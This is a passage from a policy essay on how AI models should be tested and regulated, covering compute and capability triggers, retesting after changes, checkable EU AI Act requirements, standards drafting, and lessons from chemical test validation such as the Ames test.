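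Regulators could also set thresholds by company instead of by training run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a developer's total research spending is harder to shrink than the compute behind one model. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed initiative that has not become law, lists six measures of size, including $500 million in annual AI research spending, more than 500 employees working on AI, and a 10^26 threshold that a commission could adjust. These measures would miss a small team with a clever method or a stolen model. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

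### Capability as a trigger

If compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, the trigger for testing can be based on the model's capabilities instead. Many developers already do this in voluntary safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer names in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to build a biological weapon. If a model reaches one of these capabilities, the developer must add protections or hold the model back.

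A capability trigger doesn't go out of date when training becomes more efficient, but somebody has to test the model to find out whether it must be tested. Cheap screening of every model above a low compute line would avoid this problem, provided the screening was reliable. Open Philanthropy, in a call for research proposals, warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that such rules give them. The best evidence that a model is below a danger line is that it fails an easier version of the dangerous task, and models now fail fewer and fewer of these. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests using problems that nobody has solved yet. These would be harder tests, but a model's performance on an unsolved mathematics problem is weak evidence of whether it can help someone culture a virus.

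People can also disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In the first document, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But a regulator could not base a compulsory scheme on such a threshold without specifying who decides, on what evidence, and whether the threshold applies to a model or to a company's rate of progress.

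One suggested compromise is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. It is nearly as easy to calculate as compute and more closely related to ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks, including that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A trigger based on loss alone would therefore miss whatever a model learns in that stage.

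The best argument for keeping compute in the scheme is that the size of a planned training run is known in advance, while nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. A test of the finished model, like approval at the point of sale, may come too late. A regulator can therefore use compute to decide when to start paying attention, and capability to decide how much testing to require. California may move in this direction. Recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, to standards set by the state.

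### What makes an old result expire

These triggers all concern a model's first test. REACH also relies on companies to update their files when they learn something new or sell more of a substance, and this works badly. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) lists late updates among the agency's main difficulties. Some delay is tolerable for chemicals because the substance stays the same. For products that change, regulators have developed three better methods.

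In the construction industry, a manufacturer first tests a representative sample of its product, then runs factory production control, a permanent, documented system of checks on what leaves the factory. For riskier products, an outside body inspects that system. A European cement plant, for example, tests the strength of its cement at least twice a week. The standard strength test takes 28 days, by which time a builder may have poured several floors, so the plant also monitors quicker indicators such as its raw materials and the fineness of the powder. If a manufacturer changes a material or process in a way that could significantly affect a property of the product, it must repeat the original test for that property.

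A developer could do the same by running a fixed set of tests on every version of a model it releases, and again at intervals on the version customers use. This would catch accidents, such as a software fault that switches off a filter. But factory control is meant to keep a product the same, whereas AI developers change their models on purpose, so a model may pass all the old tests and still have gained a skill that none of them covers.

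Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change someone makes after the system goes on sale that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance with the law. A change to the intended purpose also counts. Anyone who makes such a change, even a customer, takes over the provider's legal duties. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use do not count if the provider planned and documented them in the original assessment.

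American medical device law takes the idea of planned changes further. A manufacturer normally needs fresh clearance for a significant change. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan sets out the manufacturer's expected changes, the method for making and testing each one, the pass marks, and an assessment of the risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without fresh clearance, as long as each passes its tests and the device keeps the same intended use. Under such a plan, a program that looks for strokes in brain scans might be retrained every year on scans from new hospitals.

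The law also guards against predicate creep in device regulation. When a manufacturer claims that a new device is equivalent to one with a change plan, it must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally cleared, not a version modified since. AI rules could likewise require developers to compare each update with the last fully tested version, not just the previous one.

### One system, three changes

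Suppose a company sells hospitals an assistant that reads the notes on emergency patients and suggests who should be seen first. It is high-risk under the AI Act and probably a medical device in the United States. The model underneath took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. After the system has passed its assessment, the company makes three changes:

- It gives the assistant tools, so that it can search other hospitals' records and order blood tests.
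- It fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains it a little further, on a year of past cases. This takes 10^21 operations.
- It raises the reasoning budget, so that the model can write ten times as much working before it answers.

| Change | Training compute | EU substantial modification | US change control plan | Construction rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tools | No effect | Reopens: ordering tests is a new purpose | Outside the plan, so new clearance | Retest what the tools affect |
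| Fine-tune | Adds 0.0025% | Reopens if unplanned and it affects compliance | Allowed if listed and it passes | Retest accuracy, like a new raw material |
| Reasoning budget | No effect | Reopens if unplanned and it affects compliance | Allowed only if listed and it passes | Retest accuracy and speed |

None of the three changes crosses a compute threshold, although together they could turn an adviser into something that acts on its own. The model is already over the EU's threshold, so its developer has continuing duties, but the changes add no new ones. A separate EU guideline treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one, normally once the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For this model that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or 13,000 times the compute used for the fine-tune. The model also remains below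 California's threshold of 10^26 operations. California's law would not apply to the assistant's maker anyway, because it places duties only on model developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models does better. Under it, developers should update their safety reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. But the code applies to the company that developed the model, and that company may never learn what the assistant's maker has done with it.

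Of the three changes, the one to the tools most clearly counts as a "substantial modification" that reopens the assessment. Whether the other two do depends on what the company wrote in its original file and on whether the change "affects" compliance. The company makes that judgement first, and it has a reason to decide that little has changed. It also can't know the effect of a change without testing. More reasoning, for example, might make the assistant more accurate on average but so slow that nurses stop waiting for it. A sensible rule would require the company to run a short, fixed set of tests after every change, and to reopen the full assessment if any result moves by more than a stated amount in either direction. An unexpected improvement is also a sign that the old results no longer describe the system.

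### The case for evaluating all the time

Each of these rules applies only when somebody changes the product. But the assistant could get worse without any change, if a new illness appears or nurses begin to follow its advice without reading the notes. For this reason, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that evaluation should continue for as long as a system is in use. They write that benchmarks, which record fixed answers to fixed questions, do not show how people use a system and lose their value when the questions leak into training data or every model scores close to full marks.

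A test result can become outdated as newer models are released. In 2023 the research organisation RAND found that language models did not make plans for a biological attack any more viable than internet access alone did. Ho and colleagues cite this finding to show how little such exercises can settle, but it also illustrates the problem of outdated results, because the models tested are now several generations old.

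Ho and colleagues argue, more originally, that much of the necessary law already exists, at least for the American government. Federal agencies must measure how well their programmes work and check the quality of what they buy. For the most consequential systems, AI guidance from both the Biden administration and the second Trump administration adds tests in realistic conditions before use and monitoring afterwards. An agency's contracts must also leave it free to test what it has bought. Private buyers have no such protection. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product, even though it had AI governance experts on its staff. The clause was removed after last-minute negotiations.

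Testing AI systems takes considerable resources. Federal agencies reported 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before, and classed over a tenth of them as affecting safety or people's rights. Testing each of these systems, at least 170 in all, requires staff, data and some way to compare results with and without the AI. Ho and colleagues name resources and independence as the two central problems. Independence is a problem because an official who championed a system is badly placed to report that it doesn't work. They suggest matching the effort to the risk, from routine quality checks to randomised trials.

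Trials are also harder to interpret when products change this quickly. If the hospital assistant gets an update every two months, a six-month trial will cover three versions without producing firm conclusions about any of them. The trial could still show whether patients do better in hospitals that use the regularly updated assistant, which is arguably what a hospital most wants to know.

Continuing evaluation suits harms that occur often enough to measure and are limited enough to recover from. For example, a hospital can notice that its AI assistant has begun to underestimate the seriousness of chest pain and correct it within weeks. Nobody can wait for an epidemic to learn whether a model will help start one, so tests for such dangers still have to come before release, and again before any change that might add to the model's capabilities.

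## Writing requirements that can be checked

Suppose the maker of the hospital assistant must have it assessed under the EU's AI Act before sale. The Act requires that a high-risk system can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". One assessor might accept a button that lets a nurse overrule the assistant's ranking of patients. Another might want evidence that nurses notice when the ranking is wrong. Both readings are reasonable, so the company can't know in advance whether it will pass, and an authority that wanted to stop the sale would have trouble proving its case.

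Toy safety requirements had the same problem until a standard specified a cylinder and a pull test. CEN and CENELEC, the organisations writing the European standards for high-risk AI, want such details to be "objectively verifiable". This means two competent assessors examining the same product should reach the same verdict without guessing what the standard's writers meant.

### What precise requirements look like

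The EU's specification for tests that diagnose infections such as HIV or Covid-19 is a good example of requirements that can be checked. According to *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), it sets the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts should carry out the test, which measurements to record, and the thresholds for acceptance.

Each of these details closes a loophole. If the specification didn't set the number of experiments, a manufacturer could stop after a lucky run. A home test works less well for someone who has never used a swab, so a trial run entirely by nurses would make it look better than it is. And a manufacturer that could choose its own measurements might report how many infected people the test catches but not how many healthy people it wrongly identifies as infected.

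A requirement also has to be as strict as the danger warrants. IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, therefore defines four "safety integrity levels". Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly at the right moment, such as a valve shutting when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers estimate the risk if the valve fails and choose a level to match. For equipment that acts only when needed, each level corresponds to a range of failure rates.

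| Level | How often the equipment may fail when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 time in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

If the pressure becomes dangerous once in ten years, and the plant's owner will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years, the valve may fail at most once in 2,000 emergencies, which puts it at level 3. Software fails because of mistakes in its design rather than wear, and engineers find it hard to express those mistakes as a probability. For software, the standard therefore lists development and testing practices and expects more of these practices at higher levels. The car and medical device industries have adapted the same idea.

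AI fits this scheme badly. Engineers can check conventional software one component at a time and then check the combination, but they can't do that with a system that has learned its behaviour from data. For this reason, according to Pouget and Zuhdi, IEC 61508 recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems. ISO and IEC have announced TS 22440, a document on AI in safety functions, but it will be a technical specification, which they use as a forerunner of a full standard when a lot is still uncertain.

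The standards written specifically for AI are vaguer. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre assessed eight promising ones and rated the maturity and detail of each as middling or poor. IEEE 7001, one of the more precise standards, defines five measurable tiers of transparency. One requirement is a function that gives users a "brief and immediate explanation" of what the system has just done. An assessor can check that an explanation appears and is short, but has no agreed way to judge whether it is any good. Unlike the levels in IEC 61508, the tiers also aren't linked to risk, so a company cannot tell which tier its product needs.

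Like Kuch and Kirmes, Pouget and Zuhdi attribute this to the state of the science. Committees write about what they can describe, such as documentation, governance and human control. Some standards organisations even suggested that the EU shouldn't use product safety law for AI if the requirements involve "subjective testing".

Vague requirements do less damage when assessors know the product well. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 medical devices that used AI received the CE marking in Europe, more than half of them for radiology, although no standard covered AI in such devices. Most did one narrow job and were trained on a well-defined set of data, so regulators felt able to judge them. Assessors of a general-purpose model lack these advantages, because its training data are too large to inspect and its uses are too many to list.

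### Rewriting "effectively overseen"

The specification for diagnostic tests can serve as a pattern for the AI Act's phrase about oversight. For the hospital assistant, a checkable version might read:

> Sixty emergency nurses with two hours' training on the assistant each sort 50 simulated patients at the pace of a busy shift. The assistant wrongly ranks five of each nurse's patients as able to wait when they need immediate treatment. The nurses do not know how many errors to expect. The system passes if the nurses correct at least 90% of the errors within five minutes and overrule no more than 5% of its correct rankings.

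The numbers are only illustrations, and choosing real ones would take evidence and argument. But the text specifies who takes part, how many trials they do, what the assessor counts and what result is needed to pass. Without the limit on overruling correct rankings, a system could pass because the nurses found it so useless that they ignored it.

The rewritten requirement is also much narrower than the original.

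| Words in the law | What the new version tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "effectively" | Whether nurses correct gross errors in time | Small errors that add up, such as ranking older patients slightly too low |
| "overseen" | Overruling one ranking at a time | Whether anyone can switch the assistant off, or would dare to |
| "natural persons" | Alert nurses in a simulation | Tired nurses who have trusted the assistant for a year |

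No nurse could notice a slight tendency to rank older patients too low, because each ranking would look reasonable. Someone would have to analyse thousands of cases together to find it. Complacency is just as hard to test, because people pay attention when they know they are in an exercise. The hospital might also have too few nurses to check anything, or might discipline those who overrule the machine.

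The original wording covered all of these problems, if only vaguely. If a harmonised standard contained the new version, a company that followed it could be presumed to have met the requirement for oversight, and an authority worried about complacency would have to prove otherwise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each harmonised standard for the AI Act will come with an annex that maps its clauses to the legal requirements. To limit the problem, the standard's writers could state in the annex that the nurse test covers only the correction of gross errors. The company would then have to show in some other way that it has dealt with the other problems.

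A worse way to make the phrase checkable would be to require a clearly marked override button that works within two seconds. Any assessor could verify this quickly and every manufacturer could comply easily, but it would show almost nothing about oversight. Committees under pressure to write "objectively verifiable" requirements will be tempted by ones like this, because it is much easier to get assessors to agree than to design a test that measures the right thing.

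### From the Commission's request to the first standard

The European Commission has asked for AI standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. A joint committee called JTC 21 is responsible for them. CEN and CENELEC set it up in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join through their national standards bodies, and the committee decides by consensus.

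The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. A Council of the EU timeline gives the original deadline as April 2025. That month, CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. The Commission then replaced its request with one that matched the final text of the Act and set a new deadline of August 2026, when most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect. Even if the committee had met that deadline, the Commission would have had to review the standards, and companies would have had no time to apply them.

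By the autumn of 2025 the committee was going to miss its deadline. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC announced an "exceptional package of measures" to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. One measure was to have a small group of experts already active in the committee finish six of the most delayed drafts. This was a sensible way to save time, but it gave a few insiders a larger say in texts that will affect hundreds of millions of people.

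Legislators eventually moved the law's dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities among its reasons. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 rather than 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as toys, the date has moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the old dates. By then, a company that had prepared on time had probably spent money it could have saved by gambling on a delay.

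The first standard under the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management systems, arrived in the same weeks. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the two organisations approved it in June. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that they published it in July and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission had put its reference in the Official Journal. Providers of high-risk systems who follow the standard can now benefit from the presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, chiefly those in Article 17 of the Act.

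EN 18286 is a management-system standard, so an auditor can use it to check whether the maker of the hospital assistant has a procedure for testing human oversight and follows it. It leaves the number of errors the nurses ought to catch to other standards, which the committee has yet to finish. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything", which is therefore hard to accept. The Commission asked for a new standard because the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, has goals and definitions that don't match those of the Act. European companies may therefore have to run two overlapping systems.

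The missing standards also affect who does the assessing. Toymakers and some other manufacturers can assess their own products. Under the amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they may do this for a product containing high-risk AI only if they have also applied harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system itself. EN 18286 doesn't help meet this condition, because it covers quality management, which comes under a different part of the Act. If the other standards are still missing in August 2028, many manufacturers will need a notified body, and there may not be enough of them.

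Small companies may find all this hardest. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) carried out 23 interviews on how the standards affect AI providers, including start-ups, and recommended policy changes based on the problems they found. Interviews on this scale are a good way to discover difficulties but can't show how common they are. All three also have interests in the outcome. Kilian runs the AI testing company CertifAI, where Ebel also works, and sits on the board of the German AI Association, while Jäck works for an institute linked to the investment firm General Catalyst. Those interests partly conflict, since start-ups want light requirements and a testing company gains from demanding ones.

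### Private committees and public law

The EU's Court of Justice has twice considered the consequences of private bodies writing texts with legal force, in cases about crushed stone and toys. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had sued a supplier over stone that swelled and damaged a new building. The court ruled that the harmonised standard for such stone was part of EU law, even though a private organisation had written it. It also held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

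*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned a nonprofit that puts laws and standards online. It had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys, and the Commission had refused because of copyright. The court found an overriding public interest in releasing them, since people should be able to read the rules that affect them. CEN and its members sell standards to cover their costs, so the ruling threatens part of their income.

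Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, thinks the drafting should be transparent for the same reason. It asked the Commission which organisations the experts in JTC 21 work for, and the Commission answered that it held no documents with that information. In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It asked that the public be able to see the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committee's minutes and working papers. It also argued that a few large companies dominate the work.

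The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity. Seven of its officials are registered as observers and advisers to the committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the drafts. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they don't write the text, and the Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. This position is somewhat uncomfortable, because the Commission accepts responsibility for checking the result but could not tell the public who had written it.

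The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the inquiry found no maladministration. It found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it gives finished standards a meaningful review. Anjinho also made non-binding suggestions for more openness, which her office publicised two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The toy case does not settle the matter either, because it concerned finished standards and not minutes or lists of participants.

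A harder objection, which full openness wouldn't answer, is that some questions don't belong in a standards committee at all. The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter lists fifty such rights. If a program that scores job applicants gives women lower scores on average than men, legislators and courts would normally decide how large a difference is acceptable and for which jobs, and the answers vary between EU countries. The consumer group ANEC and the digital rights group EDRi argue that such decisions must "remain within the remit of the democratic process". *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer federation BEUC, proposes that a Commission board check that new bills of this type don't delegate lawmaking to standards bodies.

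Many of the people writing the standards agree. Pouget and Zuhdi report that they are reluctant to set limits for risks to fundamental rights because they feel they lack the expertise and authority. Their reluctance is to their credit, but it doesn't return the decision to parliament. Under the existing risk management standards, a company must decide which risks are acceptable, with little guidance on how. If the new ones do the same, the developer of the recruitment program will set the limit, with even less authority to do so than a committee.

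A better arrangement would separate the measurement from the limit, as American toy rules separate the pull test from the rule about the cylinder. A committee could specify how to calculate the difference in scores between men and women, and a public authority could decide how much is too much. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission set such limits. In their example, a 20% difference in job evaluations would require an investigation, and the figure for access to medical care would be much lower. The separation would be imperfect because choosing which groups to compare is already partly a political decision, as Abdu and Jacobs would point out. But it would at least make someone accountable to voters responsible for the most contested number.

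### When the regulator writes the details

The Commission, not a standards committee, wrote the precise rules for HIV tests, as "common specifications". A regulator can evidently write very precise requirements. The AI Act also allows common specifications as a fallback, like the toy regulation. But according to a recital of the Act, if a standard is late because it is technically complex, the Commission should take that into account before adopting common specifications.

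Common specifications have a clear advantage in legitimacy, because a public body answers for them, and they could also be quick. Their weak point is expertise, since a dozen officials can comment on a committee's drafts, but writing standards in ten areas from scratch is a much larger job. The common specifications for HIV tests also benefited from broad agreement among doctors on what a good test does. If nobody knows how to measure whether an AI model is robust, the Commission can't solve that by writing the standard itself. It would do best to start with subjects where the measurement is fairly well understood and the dispute is about values, such as limits on unequal treatment.

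### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, took much less time to produce than the standards. Independent experts drafted it in about ten months, between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. JTC 21 published its first standard 38 months after the Commission's first request.

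Conventional standards are hard to apply to advanced AI models because they start from a product's intended use and assess the risks of that use and of foreseeable misuse. The AI Act's expectation of "state of the art" methods for reducing risk is no easier to apply. Pouget and Zuhdi note that the Commission takes the phrase to mean well-established techniques rather than the latest experiments, and ask whether any well-established technique is good enough for these models.

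The Code deals with this by fixing the steps and leaving much of the content to the developer. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, a developer writes a framework explaining how it will identify severe risks, test for them and decide whether they are acceptable. It then reports to the EU's AI Office on how it has applied the framework to each model. This lets a developer switch to a better test as soon as one appears, whereas ISO and IEC standards usually take about three years to write and often more than five to update. But an assessor can mainly check whether a developer has followed its own framework, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

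Even the Code's organisational rules vary in how easily they can be checked. Commitment 8 requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. It also requires adequate resources for the people responsible, and a "healthy risk culture". An assessor can easily find out whether a named person is in charge of each task, but it is much less obvious how to fail a company for having an unhealthy culture.

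The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets this one commitment much as a court would, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule. It gives recommendations and a detailed checklist for the four responsibilities. If developers needed that much help more than a year after the Code appeared, the original text can't have been very clear. Still, the checklist is a sensible fix, and the rest of the Code could be improved with little effort in the same way, by publishing a flexible version first, seeing where people disagree, and then writing down the answer.

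Developers can rely on the Code to show compliance once the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but the Code carries no presumption of conformity. Regulation 2026/1744 removed the Commission's power to approve codes in a formal legal act, on the grounds that their legal effect is too limited to need one.

### Government drafts for a private committee

The American standards agency NIST has tried a mixture of public and private drafting. In its "zero drafts" project, which began in March 2025, it collects comments from anyone, writes a preliminary standard and hands it to the private committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. NIST thus runs the early stage, which small organisations find easiest to join, but if SC 42 takes up the proposal, NIST will have no more influence over it than any ordinary contributor.

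NIST chose the testing of AI as one of its two subjects. NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes a general framework to help organisations design suitable tests, but leaves out detailed instructions because the methods are changing too fast. Its most useful contribution may be the distinction between verification and validation. NIST uses "verification" to mean checking that a system meets its written specification, and "validation" to mean checking that it meets the needs of a particular use. The maker of the hospital assistant could verify that it passes the test with 60 nurses, but a children's hospital would still have to validate it for children.

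NIST also acknowledges that some objectives can't be turned into testable criteria, and that a test of a large language model often yields a likelihood rather than a certainty. A standard that explains these limits would help people who commission tests and might otherwise expect too much from them. But it would not protect anyone from a bad product, because it would set no requirement that a product could fail.

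### Choosing between the four routes

| Who drafts | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards committee, such as JTC 21 | Slow | Strong on engineering, weak on rights | Doubtful, though the Commission reviews the result |
| Government agency first, then a committee, as with NIST | Quick start, then the usual pace | Broad at first, then that of the committee | Open at the start, less so later |
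| Regulator alone, through common specifications | Could be quick, but untried for AI | Depends on its staff and on settled science | Strongest |
| Independent experts, through a code of practice | About ten months | Broad, and includes AI safety researchers | Mixed, as companies choose whether to sign |

Test methods and definitions suit a committee, because they need engineers from many companies and seldom raise questions of principle. A public authority should set limits that affect people's rights. A code makes more sense than a standard for the dangerous capabilities of the newest models, because a good test for them may be out of date within a year. This holds only if somebody revises the code often and replaces its vaguest parts with checklists. In Europe this division of work may soon change, because the Commission has proposed replacing the regulation that has governed European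 standards since 2012. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology.

Some people would say, with some justification, that all this puts too much weight on standards as a hurdle, when their main purpose is to help people use a technology. NIST wants its drafts to "unleash AI innovation", and the Commission advertises harmonised standards in similar terms. A hospital choosing between three assistants has no good way to compare them, and may well buy none. If all three had been through the same test with the same kind of nurses, the hospital could choose with some confidence, and the best manufacturer would gain most. Screw threads and electrical plugs became standard for much the same reason, and people did not think of those standards as restrictions.

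But this works only for qualities the buyer cares about. The hospital will pay for evidence that the assistant ranks patients correctly, because its own patients suffer if the ranking is wrong. It has little reason to pay for evidence that the underlying model could not help a stranger make a virus. A standard designed mainly to help sales would probably leave out that requirement, so it has to come from the law.

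## Checking that a test method works before relying on it

A law may require a developer to show that its model could not help a stranger make a virus, but the law protects nobody if the test doesn't work. The test with 60 emergency nurses could also fail. Two laboratories might run it on the same hospital assistant and reach opposite verdicts, or nurses who catch every error in the simulation might miss the same errors on a real ward. Chemical regulators want evidence on both points before they rely on a new test, and they call gathering this evidence method validation.

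The international rules come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members accept one another's safety data on chemicals if laboratories followed its test guidelines. Under the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods* (2005), a method has to be reliable and relevant. It is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it, in the same laboratory or another, and relevant if it measures or predicts the harm that regulators care about. For example, competent laboratories can all get the same figure for a chemical's melting point, but that figure doesn't show whether the chemical causes cancer.

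### How a new chemical test becomes official

Checking a test method starts with stating why regulators need the test, how what it measures relates to the harm, and what they will do with the result. A quick screening test used only to choose which chemicals to examine next can be rougher than one used to decide whether a company may sell a pesticide.

The developers then write a protocol that another laboratory could follow without their help. It lists the materials, measurements and statistics, and sets the rule for turning the numbers into a verdict. The rule is set in advance because a laboratory that chooses it after seeing the data can usually find one that gives the result it wants.

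The next step is a small trial. The developers repeat the test to see whether the results are consistent, and at least one outside laboratory tries it. Some methods fail at this stage because they work well only for their developers or only on the few chemicals the developers tried.

The remaining methods go on to a larger trial, often called a ring test, in which several laboratories test the same chemicals by the same protocol. Three or four laboratories are often enough. The organisers decide beforehand how much disagreement they will tolerate, and they send the chemicals under code numbers so that staff can't guess the right answer. Since some of the chemicals are dangerous, each laboratory may also get sealed envelopes of safety information, which staff open only in an emergency. Afterwards the laboratory returns all the envelopes and explains in writing why it opened any of them.

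Laboratories can agree with one another and all be wrong, so the organisers also check the test's relevance. They include chemicals whose known effects range from strong to none and count how often the test gets them right. Human data would be the best reference, but they are scarce, especially for harmless chemicals, which are needed to measure how often the test wrongly identifies a chemical as harmful. Animal data usually have to fill the gap.

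The results hold only for substances like those in the trial, so developers must describe the test's limits, which toxicologists call its applicability domain. A test might work for some families of chemicals and not others, or it might identify harmful substances but be unable to confirm that others are harmless.

Finally, independent scientists review the study, and regulators decide whether to adopt the method. They consider whether it is at least as useful as existing tests, whether laboratories can afford it, and whether small mistakes in procedure spoil the result. The OECD will not write a guideline that depends on one company's patented instrument, partly because that company would then have a monopoly.

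The OECD does not hold its older tests to this standard. Regulators accept many of them because they have produced useful results for decades. Nobody could properly validate the standard two-year cancer test on rats and mice, for example, because that would mean giving people suspected carcinogens.

Zuang (2023) told an American advisory committee that the principles of validation still hold but the procedure no longer reflects the state of the art. The OECD has also acknowledged that innovative methods may need new kinds of validation. According to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a revision of the guidance due in 2027 will give clearer criteria for when a method is ready and will cover combinations of tests that use a fixed rule to reach a verdict.

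### The Ames test

In the early 1970s at Berkeley, the biochemist Bruce Ames developed the best-known quick test for possible carcinogens. At the time, testing a chemical on rats and mice took two years and cost about $150,000. Ames's test took two days, and laboratories were soon selling it for $200.

The Ames test uses *Salmonella* bacteria with a defect that stops them making histidine, a nutrient they need to grow. A technician mixes the bacteria with the chemical and spreads them on a plate that contains almost no histidine. If a mutation repairs the defect in one of the bacteria, that bacterium grows into a visible colony. A few colonies appear by chance on any plate, so the technician compares the number with that on a plate without the chemical. The mixture also contains an extract of rat liver, because the liver can turn a harmless chemical into one that damages DNA.

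The test's relevance to cancer depended on the theory that most carcinogens work by causing mutations. In the first results, reported in 1975, Ames's group found that about 90% of known animal carcinogens caused mutations in the bacteria, and that about 90% of the chemicals that caused mutations were carcinogens.

Ames gave the bacteria away, and by the late 1970s more than 2,000 laboratories had asked for them (Claxton, Umbuzeiro and DeMarini, 2010, *The Salmonella Mutagenicity Assay*). International programmes then sent coded chemicals from a single batch to several laboratories. Agreement was good but far from perfect. *Feature combination networks for the interpretation of statistical machine learning models*, a paper on predicting mutagens by computer, puts the reproducibility of Ames results at 80 to 85%. The disagreements come from differences in the bacteria, dose, liver extract and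 sample purity.

Agreement is slightly higher in fresh comparisons. *Direct Comparison of the Lowest Effect Concentrations of Mutagenic Reference Substances* reports that two versions of the test gave the same verdict on 19 of 21 chemicals. *The hen's egg test for micronucleus induction (HET-MN)* describes a blind trial of another test for genetic damage, in which three laboratories agreed with one another 87% of the time and with their own repeat results 92% of the time. AI testers could compare their own agreement rates with these figures. A test can be useful to regulators even if laboratories disagree on about one result in eight, provided everyone knows the disagreement rate.

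The Ames test's match with cancer looked worse as researchers tested more chemicals. In the 1980s toxicologists paid growing attention to carcinogens that work without causing mutations. Among chemicals tested in both rats and mice, 78% of those that caused mutations also caused cancer, but so did 49% of those that did not. A positive Ames result is therefore a serious warning, but a negative one is little better than a coin toss for predicting whether a chemical causes cancer. Claxton and colleagues add that accuracy depends on the chemical family. The test predicts cancer in rodents well for aromatic amines, some of which are used to make dyes, and less well for chlorinated compounds.

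Regulators kept using the test but stopped treating its results as conclusive. Claxton and colleagues compare it to a stethoscope, which gives a doctor a reason to look further but seldom a diagnosis. For example, Tris, a flame retardant in children's nightclothes, caused mutations in the bacteria. In 1976 an environmental group asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to require a warning label. The commission banned garments containing Tris in April 1977, once it had early results from animal tests.

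### Why most alarms can be false

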